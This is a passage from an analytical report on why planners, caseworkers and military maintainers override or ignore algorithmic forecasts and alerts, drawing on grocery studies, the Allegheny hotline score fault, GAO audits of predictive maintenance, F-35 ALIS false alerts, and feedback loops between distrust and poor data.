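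### Why upward overrides look worse than downward ones

Upward changes to forecasts did poorly in the benchmark study, the grocery data and the pooled data. Optimism is a good explanation for changes in the wrong direction, but two features of the measurements may make the problem look worse than it is.

Percentage errors favour low forecasts. If demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150, a forecast of 100 matches average demand. It is off by 100 percent when demand is 50 and by 33 percent when demand is 150, an average of 67 percent. A forecast of 50 is off by 0 and 67 percent in the same two cases, an average of 33 percent. A planner who correctly raises the forecast from 50 to 100 therefore doubles the measured error. This may account for some of the 20-point gain that Fildes and Goodwin calculated for a ban on upward changes.

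Sales records leave out unmet demand, so they can also hide the harm done when planners lower a forecast. If a planner cuts a correct forecast of 100 to 80 and the shop stocks only 80, it sells 80, so her forecast looks exact and the model's looks 20 too high. Conversely, if she correctly raises a forecast from 100 to 120 but the supplier delivers only 100, sales stop at 100 and her change looks like a mistake.

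Safety stock reduces this distortion, and recording unfilled orders eliminates it. Before a firm uses its own log to justify restricting upward overrides, it should check how often it was out of stock on the days it is scoring.

### Safety stocks during the pandemic

People might add the most when conditions change suddenly and the past data behind a model becomes a poor guide. Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, tested this at one distribution centre of a European online grocer by comparing a year before the pandemic (17 products) with 2020 (28 products).

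The centre used the order-up-to rule, with a safety stock based on how far recent forecasts had missed demand. Purchasing managers found the forecasts hard to change, and the company used the stock figures in its accounts. The safety stock was the easiest number to change, so managers had a motive to change it whenever they disagreed with an order, whatever the reason.

In 2020 managers ordered well above what the rule appeared to recommend. The researchers then simulated availability, the share of days on which a product did not run out, as it would have been if the centre had followed an algorithm instead.

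| Safety stock set by | Change in availability in 2020, compared with actual orders |
|---|---|
| Spread of forecast errors over the past 30 days | +10.6% |
| Methods that track changes in the spread of errors | +16.2% |

Before the pandemic, the algorithms made no significant difference to availability. The managers may have been right that the 30-day rule adapted too slowly in 2020, since the methods that track changes did better. But in the simulation, even the 30-day rule did better than the managers' own adjustments.

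The simulation probably overstates the algorithms' performance because it treats recorded sales as demand. If the centre sold out of 80 units on a day when customers wanted 120, a simulated stock of 90 seems to last the day, although it would have run out too. The more often the centre ran out, the larger the overstatement.

The researchers also relied on an interview and the pattern of orders to infer that the company used the 30-day rule. They assumed that suppliers would have delivered the same share of an order regardless of its size. The result is a reason to test algorithms in a crisis, but because it covers so few products from one site, it is weak evidence that managers should stop intervening.

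Wang and colleagues suggest that managers gradually relied less on the algorithm because it no longer seemed to fit the situation and neither they nor its developers had time to adapt it. If that is right, a firm could do more by updating the algorithm quickly than by telling managers to trust it.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

None of these studies followed planners who received some forecasts based on correct inputs and others based on faulty ones. The closest natural experiment comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculated from administrative records.

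A fault made the live database return zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the scores shown on the screen and the correct scores.

The highest-risk cases were flagged, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers sent 66 percent of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. The table covers cases where the worker saw a score between 11 and 15.

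| Score on the screen | Cases sent for investigation | Investigated cases in which the county then offered services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | about 15% |

Cases that should have had the flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they treated cases with such scores much like those with correct scores.

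The workers had paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, the share of highest-risk cases they sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 percent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could compensate for the wrong scores because they heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history, which was correct in the records even when the model received zeros. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read the records. Workers who joined later, without that experience, might do worse.

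But the hotline workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong. Suppose a planner always orders halfway between her own estimate and the model's forecast. If both are 100, she orders 100. If a faulty input lowers the forecast to 60, she orders 80, and the log records an override of 20 units, which corrects half of the error even though she never suspected one. The hotline workers may have combined their own judgment with the model's output in a similar way. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen the model's inputs.

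This result should carry over to logistics when the planner has a source of information that does not share the fault. If a broken data feed shows no loaders at the depot, a planner who can see twenty of them in the yard will reject the model's forecast of zero seals. But if the stock record lists three seals that nobody can find, her screen shows the same wrong count that the model uses, and she will discover the error only if she walks to the bin or a mechanic complains.

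Planners also have less time for each decision than hotline workers, who consider one family at a time and know that a mistake could leave a child in danger. A planner with thousands of order lines cannot investigate each forecast, and most of her mistakes do little harm.

The hotline fault also affected the model's current inputs, not its training data. If a model was trained on faulty records, the current ones may all be correct, so a planner who checks them will find nothing to explain a bad forecast. She would have to rely on her own sense of demand, which may come from the same sales reports the model learned from. The hotline study supports giving people access to the underlying records, but it gives little reason to expect them to catch faults in old ones.

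### What override logs cannot show

Suppose four planners each cut a forecast from 4 seals to 1. The first thinks the model is useless. The second knows that half the loaders are leaving. The third has a manager who punishes leftover stock. The fourth trims every forecast. The log shows the same change for all four, but only the first case is evidence of distrust.

Incentives can change the direction of overrides without changing their frequency. In the study by Choi, Forker and colleagues, managers overrode the model equally often for independent shops and for shops the company owned. But 37 percent of their overrides for independent shops were downward, compared with 7 percent for company shops. The independent owners wanted to tie up less cash in stock and distrusted the model as a sales ploy, and the managers gave way to them.

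Planners may also override forecasts to protect their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which the choice to follow an algorithm reveals something about a worker's skill. A worker may then override a forecast he believes in, because always agreeing with the algorithm would suggest that he has nothing to add.

Habit probably explains many small changes. Fildes and Goodwin report that the food manufacturer's planners adjusted 91 percent of their forecasts, some of them very slightly, as if to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts that come up early, because by the end they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting. An analyst who used a log of these changes to measure trust would mistake fatigue for trust in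 the forecasts reviewed last.

An unchanged forecast is equally ambiguous. The national retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8 percent of their forecasts, but they had to produce more than 26,000 each week and may have doubted thousands that they never opened.

Asking planners to record a reason for each override would help, though they may write down whatever sounds acceptable. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69 percent of the companies they surveyed claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

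A firm can learn more by combining the log with a physical count. Suppose a depot counts 500 bins and finds that 300 of the stock records were wrong. If the planner overrode 40 percent of the forecasts based on wrong records and 10 percent of those based on correct ones, she was probably using information that was missing from the model. If she overrode 30 percent of both, she was not telling them apart, whether out of distrust or habit. The depot should compare products with similar sales and prices, because planners check expensive items more closely and count errors are more common for some kinds of stock. It should also use the records as they stood before the count, since overrides and corrections change the data that the planner and the next model will use.

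## What maintainers, planners and auditors report

When the US Navy first tried predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the system's prompts. Navy officials told GAO, for its 2022 report on military readiness, that incorrect algorithms and other problems had made the crew sceptical. For a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew. The sailors then acted on the prompts more often, and officials said the sailors had begun to see that the idea was valid.

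Because the Navy made both changes at once, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The crew might have followed the corrected prompts without coaching, or coaching might have persuaded them to follow the old ones. They also had more experience with the system by the second trial.

The Navy could separate the effect of corrected prompts from that of coaching and experience by correcting the algorithms for one group of machines at a time. Suppose it coaches the whole crew but corrects only the algorithms that produce prompts for pumps. If the crew's response rate rises from 10 to 50 percent for pumps and from 10 to 40 percent for generators, coaching and experience account for about 30 points of the rise for pumps, and the corrections for about 10. This estimate would be less reliable if better prompts for pumps also made the crew trust the prompts for generators.

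A higher response rate may not mean better maintenance, since a crew that has learned to follow prompts may also follow incorrect ones. GAO doesn't report the response rates or the share of prompts that were correct. It also found that the Navy had no defined and repeatable plan for evaluating predictive maintenance. The crew may have been right to ignore most of the early prompts, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell.

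### Why maintainers may ignore an accurate prompt

Officials from all four services told GAO that maintainers were sometimes reluctant to do predictive maintenance, partly because they doubted the predictions. They also said that overworked staff hesitate to service something that isn't broken yet. Between 2007 and 2021, the services lost about 29,000 uniformed maintainers, while many of their weapons stayed in use beyond their expected lives. At one site, maintainers complained that having to document predictive maintenance separately took time away from more urgent repairs.

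Even a maintainer who trusts a prompt to replace a part may not have a spare. Military units generally hand in a broken part before they get a replacement, but a part that a model predicts will fail next month still works. The services have begun to make exceptions, but when GAO visited, the Air Force had no additional spares for predictive maintenance on its KC-135 tanker aircraft. An unanswered prompt may therefore reflect a lack of spares rather than distrust.

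Successful predictive maintenance can also threaten jobs, because the services set staffing levels partly by maintenance hours. An Army transport company in Hawaii used predictive methods to adjust routine tasks such as oil changes and saved 6,100 hours of work in a year. The Army had to stop its planners from using the savings to justify staff cuts. Maintainers would therefore have had a motive to resist predictions, but GAO does not report that any did so for this reason.

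Maintainers have more reason to be cautious when a model recommends less maintenance than when it recommends more. Servicing a pump unnecessarily wastes a few hours, but wrongly delaying an inspection may lead to the loss of an aircraft. Officials told GAO that staff must be sure of the analysis before they extend the interval between inspections. A crew might therefore be sensible to follow a model's recommendations for extra work while rejecting those to skip work.

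Correct predictions alone would not solve several of these problems. In a 2022 audit cited by GAO, the Defense Department's Inspector General concluded that the services would need to provide more training before predictive maintenance saved them any effort.

The services also had trouble getting data from the machines to the analysts. The Navy increased some sensor readings from once an hour to once a second, but ships have limited bandwidth for sending them ashore. Army units didn't have enough portable computers to copy data from their vehicles. If data are lost mainly when ships and vehicles are far from base, the training data will include too little of the hard use that wears machines out.

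### How F-35 squadrons worked around false alerts

The F-35's logistics system, ALIS, flags an aircraft for grounding when the electronic record of a part is missing or corrupt. Over six months in 2019, users at one of the five bases in GAO's 2020 report had between 0 and 400 problems a week with such records.

Many of the faulty records reached the squadrons along with the parts. The Inspector General found that of 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018, 213 had no electronic record. Maintainers then had to reconstruct the records. ASDNews' *Defense Department Improves 'Ready for Issue' Rate for F-35* (2020) reports that the head of the F-35 programme told Congress this took a lot of time. The share of parts that arrived ready for issue reached a high of 83 percent in June 2020.

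Because every record must be complete, even small error rates matter. Suppose an aircraft has 100 parts with electronic records, and each record has a 99 percent chance of being sound. If errors occur independently, all 100 records would be sound on only about 37 percent of aircraft (0.99¹⁰⁰), so ALIS would flag nearly two aircraft in three. A data manager could report that 99 percent of records were sound while maintainers saw alerts on most of their aircraft.

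At the base with up to 400 problems a week, leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 missing or inaccurate records. The practice varied by base and type of part. One commander usually made his maintainers fix the data before a flight, but said that in wartime his squadron would fly anyway and accept the risk.

Squadron leaders often had good evidence that an alert was false, because the maintainers had installed the part and knew it was safe. But the records also track how much life a part has left, and a part near the end of its life may look sound. Inspecting the installation therefore does not fully replace a missing record if nobody can reconstruct the part's history. Users warned that squadrons that kept ignoring alerts might eventually ignore a real one.

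The effect on flying is hard to measure. Maurer's testimony to Congress, *F-35 Sustainment* (2020), gave figures from two bases that had started to track the time they lost to ALIS. GAO's report from the same year has two more, for time lost while contractors worked on requests to fix a problem. Each row below is one base's own count. The bases are not named, so some may appear twice.

| Reason aircraft could not fly | Period | Hours lost | Share of possible flight hours |
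|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with ALIS | October 2018 to September 2019 | 16,221 | 2% |
| Problems with ALIS | Fiscal year 2018 | 3,264 | 0.5% |
| Unresolved requests, mainly about parts records | October 2018 to September 2019 | 9,262 | 9% |
| Unresolved requests about parts | Six months | 2,200 | Not given |

Officials at the two bases that tracked ALIS told GAO that their counts were too low because the counts left out the times when commanders flew despite an alert. This omission can make ALIS appear less harmful at a base where commanders trust it less. For example, if two bases each get 100 false alerts and lose 10 hours for each one they obey, a base that obeys all of them loses 1,000 hours, while a base that obeys only 10 loses 100.

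Maurer also cites an earlier GAO finding that shortages of spare parts caused most of the F-35 fleet's poor performance, so ALIS was not the main reason the aircraft could not fly.

Users at one base estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information by hand that ALIS should have captured, roughly the work of three to five full-time employees. An Air Force base had 20 people working full time to follow up problems with ALIS and help make sure that the base's aircraft were safe.

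The users' own records carried risks too. Staff at one base feared they would overlook something critical when they tracked an aircraft's condition in spreadsheets. GAO later found spreadsheet mistakes elsewhere in the programme. When its auditors asked the F-35 Joint Program Office how it had calculated bonus payments to Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, they received three different versions of the same spreadsheet. Officials said copying errors and poor version control might explain the mistakes.

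### False alarms and conflicting reports

Missing parts records were only one cause of false alarms. Gizmodo's *AI Has Enshittified America's Advanced Stealth Fighter* quotes a Pentagon test office report that a watchdog group obtained through a freedom of information request. According to the report, the aircraft's health-monitoring system raised many false alarms, some of which led to work orders when there was nothing to repair. Engineers wrote filters to screen them out, but new aircraft software and hardware tended to produce new false alarms before engineers could update the filters.

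This resembles drift, since a filter that worked for last year's aircraft may fail on this year's. It is a separate problem from missing parts records, and fixing one would not fix the other. But a maintainer who keeps finding nothing wrong has little reason to care which problem led to the inspection.

ALIS mainly applies rules to stored records, although Gizmodo calls it an AI system. Its history therefore provides little evidence about models that learn from bad data.

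Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions*, published in February 2019, reports the test office's finding that two ALIS applications sometimes gave conflicting answers about whether an aircraft could fly a mission. The programme had known about this since 2012. A maintainer who sees both answers knows immediately that at least one is wrong, while a planner with a bad demand forecast usually has to wait for the outcome to find out.

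A maintainer in South Carolina told Defense News that ALIS sometimes gave delivery times of several years for a part, and that maintainers then phoned to find out whether they could get it sooner. The estimates may still have been right, because a call may have moved the part up the queue. This makes arrival-time records hard to learn from. If the part comes in two months, the log contains a large error in the estimate but probably no record of the call that may have caused it.

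### The replacement for ALIS

In 2020 the Pentagon announced that a new system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), would replace ALIS. According to ASDNews, the Pentagon planned to bring the first ODIN capability to the whole fleet by the end of 2021. The F-35 Joint Program Office installed the first 14 sets of new hardware between July 2021 and January 2022. Inside Defense reported that the new servers could run both the ALIS software and future ODIN applications, but that the ODIN software, once expected in 2022, had fallen behind schedule. Defense Daily reported that the start of software fielding to squadrons had been delayed again, until 2025.

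The move from ALIS to ODIN was still under way in 2026. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) reported a $47.6 million order that included work on the transition. *F-35 Lightning II*, the fiscal year 2025 report from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still refers to plans for moving ALIS software onto ODIN. Faster servers may well save maintainers time, but copying an incorrect parts record to a new machine does not correct it.

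GAO had recommended since 2014 that the Pentagon define how well ALIS should perform, because testers were checking only whether each version was better than the last. The Pentagon has now closed that gap, showing GAO in April 2026 that it had set performance targets for ODIN and a process for measuring ODIN's effect on the fleet. The targets include how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks. A squadron could meet a speed target and still get false alerts, so false alerts are worth counting separately, along with the flights that commanders approve despite them.

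During the transition, the share of time in which the fleet's aircraft could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). This drop is poor evidence about ALIS or ODIN, because Air Force officials attributed the latest decline to scarce parts, corrosion work and new aircraft that arrived unable to fly missions because their software was late.

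According to the 2026 report, the Pentagon could not fully account for its F-35 spares. It had no records of how many it had bought or where they all were, which a planning model would need. The programme office admitted that it had underestimated how many spares the fleet required. It now plans to improve its modelling of spare parts and to spend an estimated $7.3 billion more on parts and repair materials by 2031.

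A better forecast won't prevent waste if the stock count is wrong. Suppose the fleet will need 500 valves and has 200, but the records show only 120. Even with a perfect forecast, the programme would order 380 valves instead of 300 and have 80 left over. If the records showed 280, it would order 220 and be 80 valves short.

The programme office has begun counting its stock, but through fiscal year 2025 it counted only equipment worth more than $1 million. In the shops that DeHoratius and Raman audited, expensive items had smaller record errors than cheap ones. If the same is true of aircraft parts, this count will make the records look more accurate than they are, and it won't correct the records for seals and valves.

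### How distrust can make the data worse

Distrust may make poor data worse. People who doubt a system's records start keeping their own and take less care over the official ones. The official records then get worse, which gives everyone more reason to doubt them. If a model is trained on those records, its predictions also get worse. This loop would reinforce itself, like the spiral in airline bookings, but no study has followed all of it in one organisation.

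The first steps from poor data to distrust are well documented for ALIS, where bad records led to false alerts and users kept their own tallies. In the report that Defense News covered, the test office also attributed such workarounds to a lack of confidence in the system.

People who don't depend on a system also seem to enter worse data. The test office reported that contractors did not always enter information correctly or in a standard form because they did not rely on ALIS for their own work. Lockheed Martin did not use ALIS to track new aircraft on its production line until March 2018. This supports the link between disuse and bad records, but it doesn't show that distrust caused the disuse, since the contractors may have preferred the systems they already had.

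Users almost entirely gave up one part of ALIS, an application for tracking the training of pilots and maintainers and assigning qualified people to tasks. Staff at all five bases told GAO that they did not use it as intended, and four of the bases used older systems instead. A model trained on data from this application would have data on few of the qualifications that people had earned.

There is weaker evidence that distrust made the squadrons' own parts records worse. Staff who copy an inspection deadline into a spreadsheet may still enter it in ALIS, and F-35 policy requires complete records before an aircraft can fly. GAO did not measure whether records were less accurate at bases that relied more on spreadsheets.

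When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. DOT&E reports that ALIS can't log these resets automatically and that pilots have historically underreported them after landing, so the fleet's reliability figures are inaccurate. DOT&E doesn't say why pilots underreport them. A pilot may forget a reset or think it too minor to mention, so the missing records aren't evidence of distrust.

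Underreporting does most harm to a model when it differs between groups. Suppose two squadrons each have 50 resets a year, but pilots in the first report 40 and pilots in the second report 10. A model trained on the reports will learn that the first squadron's aircraft are four times as unstable, and the programme may send its engineers there even though both squadrons have the same number of resets. DOT&E has recommended automatic recording in every annual report since 2022.

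The last step of the loop, in which a model learns from the records that remain, is an inference from the theory of missing data. Suppose a workshop has 50 bearing failures and 50 seal failures a year. The mechanics order bearings through the official system, which records all 50 failures. They keep seals in a drawer and note the replacements in a notebook, and only 10 of those reach the official log. A model trained on the log will predict five times as many bearing failures as seal failures. It will give few warnings about seals, and the mechanics will conclude, correctly, that their notebook is more reliable.

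The loop need not continue until the log is empty. Suppose half of all failures always reach the log because nobody can get a part without an entry. For the other half, the mechanics' effort depends on how useful the log was last year: they enter 80 percent of these failures if last year's log was complete, and proportionally fewer if it was not. Then

share logged next year = 0.5 + 0.4 × share logged this year.

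Starting from a complete log, the share of failures logged each year falls to 90 percent, then 86, then 84, and settles at about 83. If no entries were compulsory and the same rule applied to all failures, each year's share would be 80 percent of the last, gradually falling toward zero. Compulsory entries limit the loss but don't guarantee accuracy.

Distrust can also improve data. A commander who refuses to release an aircraft until its records are correct improves the database, and a storekeeper who doubts a count may check the bin and correct the count. These corrections help only if they reach the official record. The spreadsheets that squadrons kept could also serve as an independent check on ALIS. Where the two disagree, someone can inspect the part and find out which is wrong.

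### Civilian accounts

Companies that use predictive maintenance describe it more favourably than the military services do. One airline told GAO, or GAO's industry sources, that more than 95 percent of its prompts were valid. In the workshop example from the laboratory section, only about one prompt in six pointed to a real problem. If the airline's figure is right, its mechanics have good reason to act on the prompts. Industry sources also credit predictive maintenance with 20 percent fewer roadside breakdowns in trucking. But these figures come from firms that use or sell the technology, and companies whose trials failed have little reason to volunteer their results.

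People who build models report more data problems when researchers ask them directly. *Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work*, published in 2021 by Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, draws on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Ninety-two percent of them had experienced at least one "data cascade", the paper's term for a data problem that causes growing harm at later stages of a project.

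These practitioners worked in fields such as health care, farming and conservation, so the figure is not an estimate for logistics. It also doesn't mean that 92 percent of projects failed. The more useful finding for planners is that when a model was trained on tidy data, problems caused by dirt, weather or shifting equipment in the field could take two or three years to appear, usually after the model was already in use. A depot that judges a new model after a three-month trial could easily miss such a fault.

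The interviews also suggest why the records were poor. Practitioners described field workers who had to collect data on top of their normal jobs, often with little training or reward. The maintainers who told GAO that extra documentation kept them from urgent repairs were describing the same burden firsthand. Each group has an interest in its version, since developers can blame careless entries and maintainers can blame a badly designed system. But both accounts point to the same weakness, which is that the people who enter the data do the extra work of making it accurate while others get most of the benefit.
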